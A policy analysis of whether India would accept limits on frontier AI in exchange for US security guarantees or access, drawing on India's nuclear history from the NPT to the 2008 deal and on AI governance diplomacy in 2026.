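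If the United States and China both stopped frontier development, the copies in India would stay no more than five to twelve months behind. That would make restraint easier for India to accept, unless the agreement also banned further work on open models, as the MIRI draft would do above fairly low limits.

India can protect itself cheaply in case Chinese developers suddenly stop publishing their models. A public archive could download every important open model while it is still available and store it with its licence, the software needed to run it and the results of Indian security tests. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

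## Could security ties replace a capability of India's own?

A promise of protection can persuade a country to do without a weapon in two ways. The country needs the weapon less if it expects its protector to deter its enemies, and the protector can threaten to leave if the country builds the weapon anyway. American governments have used both reassurance and this threat with allies that considered nuclear weapons, and most of those allies gave up the idea. India asked for protection in the 1960s but never got a promise it could use, and it has no American promise of defence today. An American promise now would mainly guard against invasion, which has little to do with most of what frontier AI might do for India.

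### Guarantees and nuclear weapons

Some scholars have found that countries in a defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to try to build their own bombs, while others found no effect. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, improved the data, examined why the earlier studies conflicted, and compared many countries with and without guarantees. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), who edited the journal issue that carried the study, write in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the effect appears whether one counts countries that explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

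Great powers choose whom to protect, so this kind of comparison cannot establish cause and effect. Guarantees work better than they appear to if great powers mostly protect countries in great danger, which have the strongest reasons to want a bomb, and less well if they mostly protect countries that would have obeyed them anyway.

Bleek and Lorber also studied South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. Its interest in the bomb grew as American protection weakened, and its government began a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. In 1976, South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium because Washington had put the whole alliance in question and it might have lost American protection altogether.

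Gene Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), thinks the threat of abandonment does more than reassurance to stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. He examined West Germany's interest in them between 1954 and 1969. The country hosted hundreds of thousands of American soldiers, had a treaty promise of defence, and held American nuclear weapons that its own troops could handle. Its leaders still wanted a bomb because they could never be sure that the Americans would stay. They backed down only when Washington threatened to abandon them if they went ahead and promised to keep protecting them if they did not. Gerzhoy argues that such a threat works better the more the ally depends on its protector militarily, and West Germany could not have defended itself against the Soviet Union alone.

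He also counted the countries under American protection during the Cold War. Twelve of the 27 explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite it, and Britain and France went on to build them. This suggests that a guarantee alone often leaves an ally looking for other safeguards. It is still consistent with Bleek and Lorber, since even more countries might have sought weapons without protection.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, admires the study but asks what a protector has to offer. In the 1960s the United States proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. When President Johnson abandoned the plan, West German interest in a national weapon revived, even though American troops stayed in the country. So a share in control may have mattered to the Germans as much as protection. That supports the earlier suggestion that India would value a vote in a joint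 AI project.

India does not rely on the United States for its defence as West Germany did, and this is the difference that matters most to Gerzhoy's argument. India has its own nuclear weapons, hosts no American troops and buys its arms from several countries, so Washington has no protection to threaten to withdraw. It would first have to give India a guarantee and then wait, perhaps for decades, until the Indian armed forces had come to rely on it. Strategic autonomy is meant to prevent that reliance. India does depend heavily on American chips, so a threat over chips would be much closer to the pressure on West Germany than a threat over troops.

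A generous guarantee could also reward the wrong behaviour. *Securing guarantees*, a University of Texas thesis by Phillips, argues that pursuing a nuclear weapon can lead great powers to strengthen their commitments. If the same held for AI, India would get a better offer by starting a frontier programme than by forgoing one.

America's allies already have the security ties India would be asking for, yet they do not seem entirely satisfied either. Dalton (2026) reports that officials, politicians and analysts in Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing the merits of nuclear weapons for American allies.

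### India's search for a guarantee

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. President Johnson promised that countries without nuclear weapons would have America's "strong support against some threat of nuclear blackmail" if they needed it. Members of India's parliament who wanted an Indian bomb were pressing the prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri. In London that December, he suggested that the nuclear powers together guarantee the safety of countries without such weapons. As a hedge, he also allowed India's atomic scientists, at about the same time, to begin work on a nuclear explosive, officially for peaceful uses.

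Indira Gandhi, who followed Shastri, sent her secretary, L.K. Jha, to Moscow, Washington, London and Paris in the spring of 1967. While he was away, a senior Indian official told the news agency AFP that India would renounce nuclear weapons if the major nuclear powers gave it effective protection against China. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the report. The official's statement is the clearest evidence that India might once have given up a strategic capability in return for protection by other countries. However, he spoke anonymously and also claimed that India was on the verge of developing nuclear weapons, seven years before its first test. He had good reason to exaggerate, because India would get nothing for renouncing weapons it could not build.

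Jha reported home on 2 May in a top-secret note, *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'* (1967). India had told the Americans that it wanted a guarantee convincing enough to deter an aggressor and to reassure the public in countries without the bomb. The Soviet Union had offered a draft declaration, but Jha thought its central promise was weak. It said only that the nuclear powers on the Security Council "will have to act immediately", but India wanted the Soviet Union to state that it would act. Jha wrote a stronger version, which Soviet officials rejected without giving specific objections.

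On the American side, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not want to ask the Senate for new authority, so he preferred a statement that added nothing to America's existing duties under the United Nations Charter. Jha concluded that neither superpower would accept a new legal commitment, since it might require unlimited soldiers and money. He also doubted that a commitment would guarantee action. If the politics were unfavourable, he wrote, a government could always find an excuse to delay, act half-heartedly or do nothing.

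India had also made its request harder to grant by asking for a promise to every country without nuclear weapons, whatever the merits of the dispute. It did so because a promise to India alone would have looked like an alliance. Jha saw that the more countries a guarantee covered, the vaguer it would have to be. He thought both superpowers would take the strongest possible action against a Chinese attack on India in the near future, "guarantee or no guarantee", but would never promise as much to everyone. An AI bargain would raise the same problem today. Washington could offer India something precise, which would look like an alliance, or offer all its "trusted partners" something too vague to rely on.

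Moscow also pressed India strongly to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though Jha met no such pressure in the Western capitals. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, told the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, on 18 April that the treaty as it stood was "not saleable" in India. He hoped nobody would mistake India's reluctance for a secret wish to build a bomb, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. By September the proposed joint guarantee had almost no chance. Dawn reported that Moscow had rejected it, and that American officials had persuaded Morarji Desai, India's deputy prime minister, that it was impractical. The Americans still expected India to sign the treaty.

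What finally emerged was Security Council Resolution 255 of June 1968.

| What India asked for in 1967 | What Resolution 255 offered in 1968 |
|---|---|
| Protection against nuclear attack and nuclear blackmail | Covered both |
| Guarantees from as many nuclear powers as possible, including both superpowers | Statements of intention from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain |
| Immediate action, with the Security Council considering the matter afterwards | Immediate action through the Council, and a reminder of the right of self-defence |
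| Help for any country without nuclear weapons | Help for countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The resolution said that the nuclear powers on the Council "would have to act immediately", nearly the same words that Jha had found too weak the year before. India abstained, and because it never joined the treaty, even this mild assurance did not cover it. The government in Taiwan still held China's seat on the Council, but Beijing took the seat in 1971 and could then veto any action against itself.

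### Protection without a promise

India had no security guarantee, but Andrew Kennedy argues in *India's Nuclear Odyssey* (2011) that it sought and received implicit support from the superpowers against China in the 1960s and 1970s, which made the bomb less urgent. By the late 1980s, Soviet support was fading and Rajiv Gandhi's diplomatic initiatives had failed, and India quietly assembled an arsenal. It developed a more open one in the 1990s, which Kennedy attributes to the loss of outside backing and the failure of diplomacy as well as to the Bharatiya Janata Party's coming to power.

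Jha's note supports Kennedy's account because it shows a senior official expecting help from both superpowers, though neither had promised it. The 1974 test is harder to reconcile with that account, because India carried it out less than three years after its treaty with Moscow, when Soviet support was strong. The best way to reconcile them is to distinguish having a capability from using it fully. Soviet protection did not stop India from learning to make a nuclear explosive, but it probably helped delay a usable arsenal by more than a decade.

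If India treated AI in the same way, good relations with Washington might keep it from spending heavily on a frontier model for years, while its developers kept learning how to train one. The United States could get that much restraint without a formal agreement, but the restraint would last only as long as India felt supported.

### American and Quad ties in late 2026

In October 2025 the Indian and American defence ministers, Rajnath Singh and Pete Hegseth, signed a ten-year framework for defence cooperation. It covers exercises, arms production, technology and information-sharing, and follows similar agreements from 2005 and 2015. Other agreements already let the two armed forces use each other's supplies, communicate over encrypted American equipment and exchange detailed maps and satellite data. Neither country promises in any of these documents to fight for the other.

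The Quad does not go that far either. India's foreign ministry has described it as "a valuable forum for discussion" (Hindustan Times' *Quad meet unlikely this year amid strain in ties*). But some of its work is useful to India's armed forces. Its members track ships that have switched off their transponders, and in 2024 they agreed to extend this to the Indian Ocean through an Indian Navy centre near Delhi (Hindustan Times' *Quad Leaders Summit likely to be held in November*). They also share intelligence on terrorist networks. In November 2025, an attack near the Red Fort killed 15 people. A Quad working group met in Delhi weeks later and called for those responsible to face justice (The New Indian Express' *Quad holds counterterrorism dialogue; summit still some distance away*).

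The leaders of the four Quad countries met in Manila on 17 November 2026, for the first time in more than two years. They approved an $85 million programme called the AI Accelerator, which will help countries across the Indo-Pacific get and use "trusted" AI, according to Business Standard's *Quad leaders back $85 mn AI push, Mumbai business forum*. President Trump said he wanted countries with shared values to lead in critical technology (NDTV's *In Manila, PM Modi And Trump Give Quad New Strategic Direction*). At the IndiaAI Mission's prices, $85 million would pay for about a sixth of one training run like Grok 4's, and the programme has to serve the whole region. Because it helps countries use AI, it is no substitute for India building its own.

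The Quad leaders agreed to cooperate more closely against cyber attacks and to share more information about activity at sea. Their patrol aircraft will train together off Guam in March 2027. India's foreign secretary said the purpose was to deal with problems such as illegal fishing and trafficking (Hindustan Times' *Quad leaders unveil initiatives to boost Indo-Pacific trade, connectivity; oppose coercion*). The same aircraft hunt submarines, so the training would also be useful in a war with China, though India evidently prefers not to say so.

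The meeting also followed two bad years. India was due to host the summit in 2025, but preparations stalled after Trump imposed a 50 per cent tariff on Indian goods. His administration also raised the fee to $100,000 for the visas that many Indian engineers use. He was due to travel on from Manila to meet Xi in China. ETV Bharat's *Quad To Hold Miliary Exercise, Deepen Business Links* (2026) described the friendly words as a relief but said it was not certain that the Quad was a priority for him.

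In *The G2 illusion* (Business Standard, 2026), Amitabh Mattoo writes that India sees itself treated almost as an antagonist while the White House embraces Pakistan. He thinks the United States and China disagree about too much to run Asia together, but he fears they will make a series of small deals, each defensible by itself, that gradually harm America's partners. For example, Washington might let China buy better chips in return for rare earths. That would improve Chinese models and make India less secure, without the United States breaking a promise to anyone. Trump and Xi made no progress on export controls when they met in September, but they have kept meeting.

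By Kennedy's reasoning, weaker outside support should make India want a capability of its own. A formal guarantee would therefore be worth more to India now than when relations were warm, but Indian officials would find it harder to believe.

### What a guarantee could not replace

Let V_w be the value to India of its own frontier model in preventing or fighting a war, V_c its value in cyber defence and V_e its value to the economy. If a guarantee stops a share g of the wars that India would otherwise face, the model's remaining value is

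(1 − g)V_w + V_c + V_e.

A nuclear weapon does nothing for cyber defence or growth, so a guarantee that stops four wars in five (g = 0.8) removes about four-fifths of its military value and leaves little except prestige. If the 200 that a successful Indian AI model was worth in the earlier bargaining example were made up of 40 for war, 60 for cyber defence and 100 for the economy, the same guarantee would cut the war portion to 8 and the total only to 168. These numbers are invented too, but the total would fall only slightly under any division in which war was a small part. India's own nuclear weapons already deter an invasion, so g would probably be much lower than 0.8.

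The guarantee would have some value of its own, which the earlier bargain formula counts as S, the added security. In that example, the deal was worth 41 to India, including 5 for security, and India refused if it valued its option to build at 50. For India to accept, S would have to be more than 14. S should include only the help that India would not have received anyway. If Jha was right that a great power will defend India when it has a reason to and find an excuse when it does not, a signed promise adds less than it appears to.

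Cyber attacks show the gap most clearly. In 2022 Recorded Future, an American security company, reported that hackers probably backed by the Chinese state had targeted at least seven control centres for the power grid in northern India, near the disputed border in Ladakh. No American president would go to war over that, and China would know it. Even a formal ally gets limited help. In 2022 Iran attacked the Albanian government's computers, closing many public services. NATO members have agreed that a cyber attack could trigger their mutual-defence clause, but Albania, a member, decided not to invoke it. After the damage was done, the United States helped by sending specialists to search Albanian networks and imposing sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry.

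A security guarantee would do even less for economic growth. Suppose that being without the best AI lowered India's growth from 6.5 to 6 per cent a year. After ten years, an economy that began at $4 trillion would produce about $345 billion a year less than it otherwise would have. By comparison, American military aid to Israel, among the most generous that Washington gives, is $3.8 billion a year. But India would suffer such a loss only if it could not rent or download good models, so reliable access to them would do far more to prevent it than a promise of defence.

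Protecting access to a tool also differs from protecting a country against attack. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, found that an alliance with a nuclear-armed country prevents armed conflict more effectively than nuclear weapons stationed on the ally's territory. Potential attackers seem to respond more to the promise of defence than to the weapons. For AI, holding the model is better than being promised access to it, because model weights on an Indian machine keep working whatever Washington decides.

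An alliance could also prevent India from helping to verify AI agreements. Tran argues that when the United States and China cannot check each other's AI, a technically capable country with ties to both can gain influence by certifying and auditing systems. India could hope to do this under an agreement to limit frontier AI, perhaps by supplying inspectors, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept them if India had just placed itself under American protection.

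### Narrower offers

Washington could more plausibly offer help with particular dangers. In cyber defence, the most useful offer would be early notice of flaws in widely used software. American companies could search that software with their best models and tell Indian agencies what to repair before the flaws became public. India would not have to send sensitive data abroad, a requirement that has kept CERT-In from making much use of Mythos. But American intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret so that they can exploit them, and India could not tell which ones they had withheld. Programs written in India for Indian customers would need a separate arrangement.

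The United States could also send specialists to search Indian networks, as it did in Albania. India might let them into a hospital system after an attack. But it would be very unlikely to let American military personnel into the networks of its army or nuclear laboratories, where a weaker Indian model would be the greatest handicap.

An American promise to warn India of AI incidents should be easy to agree on. Such incidents might include a model escaping its developer's control, or a theft of weights that puts a dangerous model in criminal hands. India already has similar arrangements with Pakistan, a much less friendly country. The two have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, and in 2007 they agreed to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons. But a warning is useful only if India can act on it. If a model attacked computer networks,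 India would still need tools good enough to defend them. And since the United States would want Indian warnings in return, it could not easily present its own warnings as something offered in exchange for India's restraint.

India's generals would probably value help in a border crisis most. During the 2020 standoff in Ladakh, Indian soldiers received American cold-weather clothing and the navy leased two American surveillance drones. In December 2022, Indian troops pushed back a Chinese patrol at Yangtse, in the eastern Himalayas. US News & World Report later reported that the American military had given India live information about Chinese positions and troop numbers, but the White House would not confirm the report.

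An agreement could make this help routine, with satellite images and early warnings of Chinese troop movements arriving all year. American models would sort the images faster than Indian analysts can. But India already gets some of this help without promising anything, because the United States has its own reasons for not wanting China to win. Washington can also stop the help at any time. In March 2025 it suspended intelligence-sharing with Ukraine for about a week, during Ukraine's war with Russia, to pressure the Ukrainian government. India had approved 52 surveillance satellites of its own in 2024.

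## Would India accept limits that the leading powers escape?

India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. But in 2008 it accepted permanent international inspections at most of its power reactors, because it could choose which reactors to exempt and would get fuel and technology in exchange. On that record, India might accept limits on part of its AI industry if it got enough in return, but it would probably refuse a treaty that allowed only the United States and China to build frontier models.

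### From the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the 1998 tests

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a member keep its nuclear weapons if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, though it must promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and opens all its peaceful nuclear facilities to inspectors. China qualified with its 1964 test, but India had not tested a device by the cutoff and could join only as a country without nuclear weapons.

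American and Soviet diplomats drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. In 1965 India had asked that the nuclear powers stop making more bombs and begin to disarm while other countries renounced the bomb. The final text set no deadline for disarmament and required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. India abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and it has never signed. It objected to the unequal terms, but it also had a nuclear-armed neighbour, China, and had just failed to get a security guarantee against it.

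India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the test peaceful. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and to whom. From 1992 they would sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, a rule that shut India out almost completely.

India once offered to renounce nuclear weapons on equal terms. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers destroy all their weapons by 2010, while countries that could build such weapons promised not to. The nuclear powers showed little interest, and in 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the treaty permanent. The next year India was one of three countries to vote against a ban on nuclear test explosions. It complained that the nuclear powers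 had already done enough tests to keep improving their weapons by computer simulation. India could make the same complaint about a ban on large AI training runs if the leading powers kept the frontier models they had already trained.

In May 1998 India tested five more nuclear devices. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", an article in the American journal Foreign Affairs. He pointed out that the nuclear powers and their allies were all protected by these weapons while telling India that it did not need them. If the weapons made five countries safer, he saw no reason why they would be dangerous in Indian hands. He concluded that India's security required either worldwide disarmament or an equal right to protect itself.

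This is a good reply to the view that only certain countries can be trusted with nuclear weapons. But if each new nuclear power raises the risk of war, an unfair rule can still make every country safer, including those it treats unfairly. Supporters of a limit on frontier AI would probably make the same point to India, and they would need better evidence of the danger than Indian officials have accepted so far.

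India's record on chemical weapons suggests that it does care about equal treatment. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans these weapons for every member, including the United States, Russia and China, and subjects them all to inspection. India joined at the start, declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent, and had destroyed all of it by 2009. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because chemical weapons were of little use to a country that was about to have nuclear ones, and staying out would have restricted India's trade in chemicals with members. India nevertheless accepted a binding, verified ban on a weapon it already had.

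After India's 1998 nuclear tests, American officials spent more than two years urging it to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India instead announced its own moratorium on testing, and it has neither tested nor signed the treaty since. The moratorium has prevented Indian tests as well as a signature would have, but India can end it whenever it likes.

### The nuclear deal of 2005–2008

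In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen nuclear trade between their countries. India had 22 power reactors running or under construction. It promised that by 2014 it would put 14 of them under permanent inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. It kept the other eight out of inspection, along with its experimental fast breeder reactors and everything in its weapons programme. It would also decide for itself whether each future reactor was civilian.

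India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, tighten its export controls and support negotiations on a worldwide ban on producing material for bombs. It did not agree to stop producing such material itself or to give up any weapons. Critics objected that imported fuel would free India's scarce uranium for bombs, and the deal did not prevent this.

In return, Congress exempted India from the American law that had ended the fuel supply to Tarapur. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve that would last the lifetime of the inspected reactors. If the supply failed, the United States would work with countries such as Russia, France and Britain to restore it, and India reserved the right to take undefined "corrective measures". But in September 2008 Bush told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments and not legally binding. American law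 would also end the trade if India conducted another nuclear test.

The 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, also had to agree, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter conditions. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the promise of a moratorium, and the next day the group waived its rule for India. The waiver probably protects India better than the American assurances, because India can now buy uranium from several countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan. American companies have yet to complete a reactor in India under the deal.

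This is the clearest case of India accepting limits in exchange for access. For three decades India had refused to let inspectors into all its nuclear sites, even when American fuel supplies depended on admitting them, but it then agreed to permanent inspections at most of its power reactors. The limits were legally binding, and foreign inspectors would check them. They were also unequal, because the NPT does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept any inspections, and their voluntary agreements let them withdraw sites. India therefore accepted a limit that the leading powers escape, but only on its civilian industry, and it decided which facilities counted as civilian.

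A similar AI deal might limit training at India's commercial data centres, with inspections, and leave a military data centre out. Suppose the exempt site had 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, it would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days, so the exemption would make the ceiling pointless. A run like Grok 4's would take the same site four years. A treaty with a much higher ceiling could therefore tolerate an Indian exemption, provided somebody counted the chips going in.

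### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

In 2005 India had a nuclear weapons programme to protect, but today it has no frontier AI model, so it would lose less by renouncing frontier AI. It would also have less to bargain with, since Washington made an exception for India largely because India already had the bomb and was not going to give it up. The better comparison is with 1968, when India was six years from its first nuclear test and still refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That makes the nuclear record more discouraging for a bargain than the 2008 deal alone suggests.

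The NPT's cut-off date gives India another reason for caution. China first tested a nuclear device 26 months before that date and became a recognised nuclear power, while India first tested one seven years after it and did not. An Indian official who expected an AI treaty to favour existing frontier developers would want India to have a frontier model, even a mediocre one, before any treaty was agreed.

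Countries that renounce nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power, because inspectors can check whether uranium goes into a reactor or a bomb. The same AI model can write business software and find flaws in an enemy's networks, so India could not give up the military uses without losing commercial ones. This makes a limit on AI harder for India to accept than one on nuclear weapons. But India would also find it harder to go without foreign AI technology than without foreign nuclear fuel. Nuclear power provided only about 3 per cent of its electricity in 2008, so it could live with a fuel shortage. By contrast, its exports of software and related services earn more than $200 billion a year, and its companies could lose customers within months if competitors had much better models.

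AI models go out of date quickly, whereas a nuclear weapon that worked in 1998 still deters an enemy today. A single great effort would therefore not keep India among the leaders, which weakens the case for insisting on building a leading model before it signs a treaty. But the speed of change makes a long negotiation risky. The nuclear deal took more than three years. If the compute needed for a given model falls threefold each year, as assumed earlier, a ceiling proposed at the start of such talks would by the end permit models that had first needed about 30 times as much compute as the ceiling allowed. The other parties might then want to lower a limit that India had spent years negotiating.

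India had some uranium and built most of its own reactors, so it could continue its nuclear programme slowly under an embargo. But it buys its chips abroad, and a chip embargo would stop a frontier AI programme within a few years. This dependence makes India easier to push into a deal. However, the countries controlling the chips could also hold India back without its agreement, so they might see little reason to offer concessions to get it.

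Because of these differences, India would lose less by accepting limits than it would have in 1968, and more by refusing them. But a rule that binds only some countries would look no fairer to an Indian parliament.

### India's conduct on AI rules in 2026

India has willingly signed general principles. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a non-binding declaration on inclusive, human-centred AI. Both the United States and China endorsed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The declaration called for equitable AI but did not address the control that a few countries and companies have over the computing power needed for frontier models. Frontier companies also promised to publish data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. Mark Brakel of the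 Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained that delegates had discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, supported human oversight and called the United Nations the right place to build agreement. He added that developing countries must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could participate meaningfully in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). If India followed that sequence literally, it would want help with chips and skills before it discussed limits.

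In September Finland and Norway launched an appeal for stronger oversight, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. The appeal seeks to do this without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

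The first signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. They included India's fellow BRICS members South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not India. By 1 October, 28 countries had endorsed the call, according to The Indian Express' *Don’t wait for consensus on AI governance*. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that leaders from 31 countries met online later that month, after which experts were to study possible international mechanisms.

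No Indian official appears to have explained publicly why India stayed out. Jaishankar came closest that week, when he called for greater inclusion of developing countries in AI governance, as Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reports. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* suggests that India preferred to keep its options open and notes that it has long opposed rules that would freeze the capability gap. That is plausible, but Japan, South Korea and Britain did not sign at first either, so India's absence may have had little to do with its nuclear experience. If India is reluctant to endorse even an appeal that would not have stopped it from training anything, it will be much harder to persuade to sign a treaty with a ceiling.

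On 9 November, France led a similar effort, the Paris Call, with five other countries and ten AI companies. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* does not list India among the first signatories, but others can still sign.

On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said that safety rules should come from a consultation that included India and other countries, not from the United States and China alone. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) also quotes Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, who pointed out that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. India would have a better claim to help write the rules if it had more of its own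 tests to offer.

The next day, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. This was a change of policy, because Krishnan had said in December 2025 that the government was not planning an AI law. On 23 October Vaishnaw said the risks had "crossed a threshold" and that humans must be able to stop AI systems that go out of control. He wanted any Indian law to be globally aligned, and expected India to join the talks as one of the world's top three or four AI ecosystems, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*.

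He also gave the nuclear industry as the model for international rules on AI, because countries had agreed on its principles together. This is an odd example for an Indian minister if he meant the NPT. He may have been thinking of nuclear safety, where India has joined the main convention on the same terms as everyone else.

The paper was late. In mid-November officials hoped to publish it in December and were considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, according to unnamed sources in NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*. On 24 November the paper was still being vetted internally, and officials preferred to rely on existing laws where they could, adding rules on liability and testing standards (NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*). A national law of this kind would fit O'Keefe's proposal, in which each member regulates its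 own frontier developers, but it would do little to prepare India for a ban on training frontier models.

### The American and Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI since 2023. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed AI guardrails but made no formal arrangement. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng spent about eight hours in New York preparing for Xi's visit to Washington, and considered a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents.

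Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi then agreed to create a channel for reporting such incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two leaders did not agree to slow frontier model development or to limit anyone's training runs.

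The Tribune compares the incident channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Washington and Moscow knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but the United States and China have not publicly defined an AI incident or said what each must report. If an American model escaped and attacked a bank in Mumbai, the agreement would not oblige either country to tell India.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

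Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

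India has little reason to object to any of this, and would benefit if it prevented an accidental war. But Indians worry that if the United States and China start by exchanging testing methods, they may go on to agree on which models are dangerous, and then on who may build them. That would take much more trust than the two have shown. However, other countries would find it hard to change a shared American and Chinese definition of a dangerous model once both had written it into their export rules.

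### Raja Mohan's three questions

In *AI is now a great-power game. That poses a test for India*, the foreign-policy scholar C. Raja Mohan thinks India should welcome any agreement between the United States and China that makes AI less dangerous. He then raises three questions for India.

He first asks how India should deal with the contest between Washington and Beijing. India has joined Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO, but as a member of BRICS it cannot avoid China's ideas about AI. In practice, India uses both countries' technology, and it could not continue to do so if Washington made it choose.

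His second question is how India can speak for developing countries when China has more to give them. India's message about AI for development was well received at the Delhi summit, but China can back its own message with models, hardware and infrastructure. India would have more influence over the terms of a bargain if other countries followed its lead, but Kenya or Indonesia has no particular reason to wait for India if it can get what it needs from China.

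Raja Mohan's third question, which bears most directly on frontier AI, is whether a dialogue about stability could turn into an effort to make rules for everyone else. He fears an AI "condominium", or joint rule by two powers, and technology controls that discriminate against other countries. The history of the nuclear order, he writes, gives India "ample reason for caution". But he also thinks the two powers' rivalry and competition for markets may limit their cooperation and give India some leverage. He advises India to work closely with trusted partners while building up its own computing power, chips, models and skills.

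His advice is sensible for a country that expects the rivalry to last. But if the two powers reached an agreement soon, India would have only a year or two, which is too short to build a frontier industry, and it would do better to influence the terms early. The Tribune recommends that India use its leverage now to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold". The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* goes further, arguing that India should join any open framework but accept oversight only in exchange for fair access to computing power and models.

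Some Indians want limits for their own sake. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) criticises the BRICS leaders for offering no restraint on frontier development at their Delhi meeting. He proposes a temporary and verifiable pause, provided that American and Chinese companies cannot use it to preserve their lead. India could support such a pause without giving up its objection to unequal rules, but the leading powers would need a reason to accept a condition that might end their advantage.

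### Rival offers and a joint demand

India got its nuclear deal from a government that wanted a strong India to balance China, and the same rivalry helps India now. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that Washington gave Krishnan its June assurance while it was enlarging Pax Silica to counter China. *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that on 15 November the ten governments signed a declaration that made protecting those supply chains a "shared endeavour" and planned five working groups. Four days later Trump was in Shenzhen with Xi. Washington has good reason to keep India friendly while it is competing and negotiating with Beijing in the same week.

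Suppose, though, that someone demands that India renounce frontier AI and threatens to cut off its supply if it refuses. Let A be the value of the American supply India would lose, C the value of what China would provide instead, and R the value of what India could still use if both stopped selling (installed chips, downloaded models and its own models). If only the United States makes the demand, India loses A − C by refusing. If the United States and China make it together, India loses A − R. As before, H is the value India places on keeping its option to build, and India refuses when H is greater than the loss. The results below set A at 80, with the other numbers invented to match.

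| Demand | Cost of refusing | If H = 50 | If H = 70 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| American alone, and China supplies models and chips (C = 60) | 20 | Refuses | Refuses |
| American alone, and China supplies only models (C = 35) | 45 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Joint (R = 20) | 60 | Accepts | Refuses |
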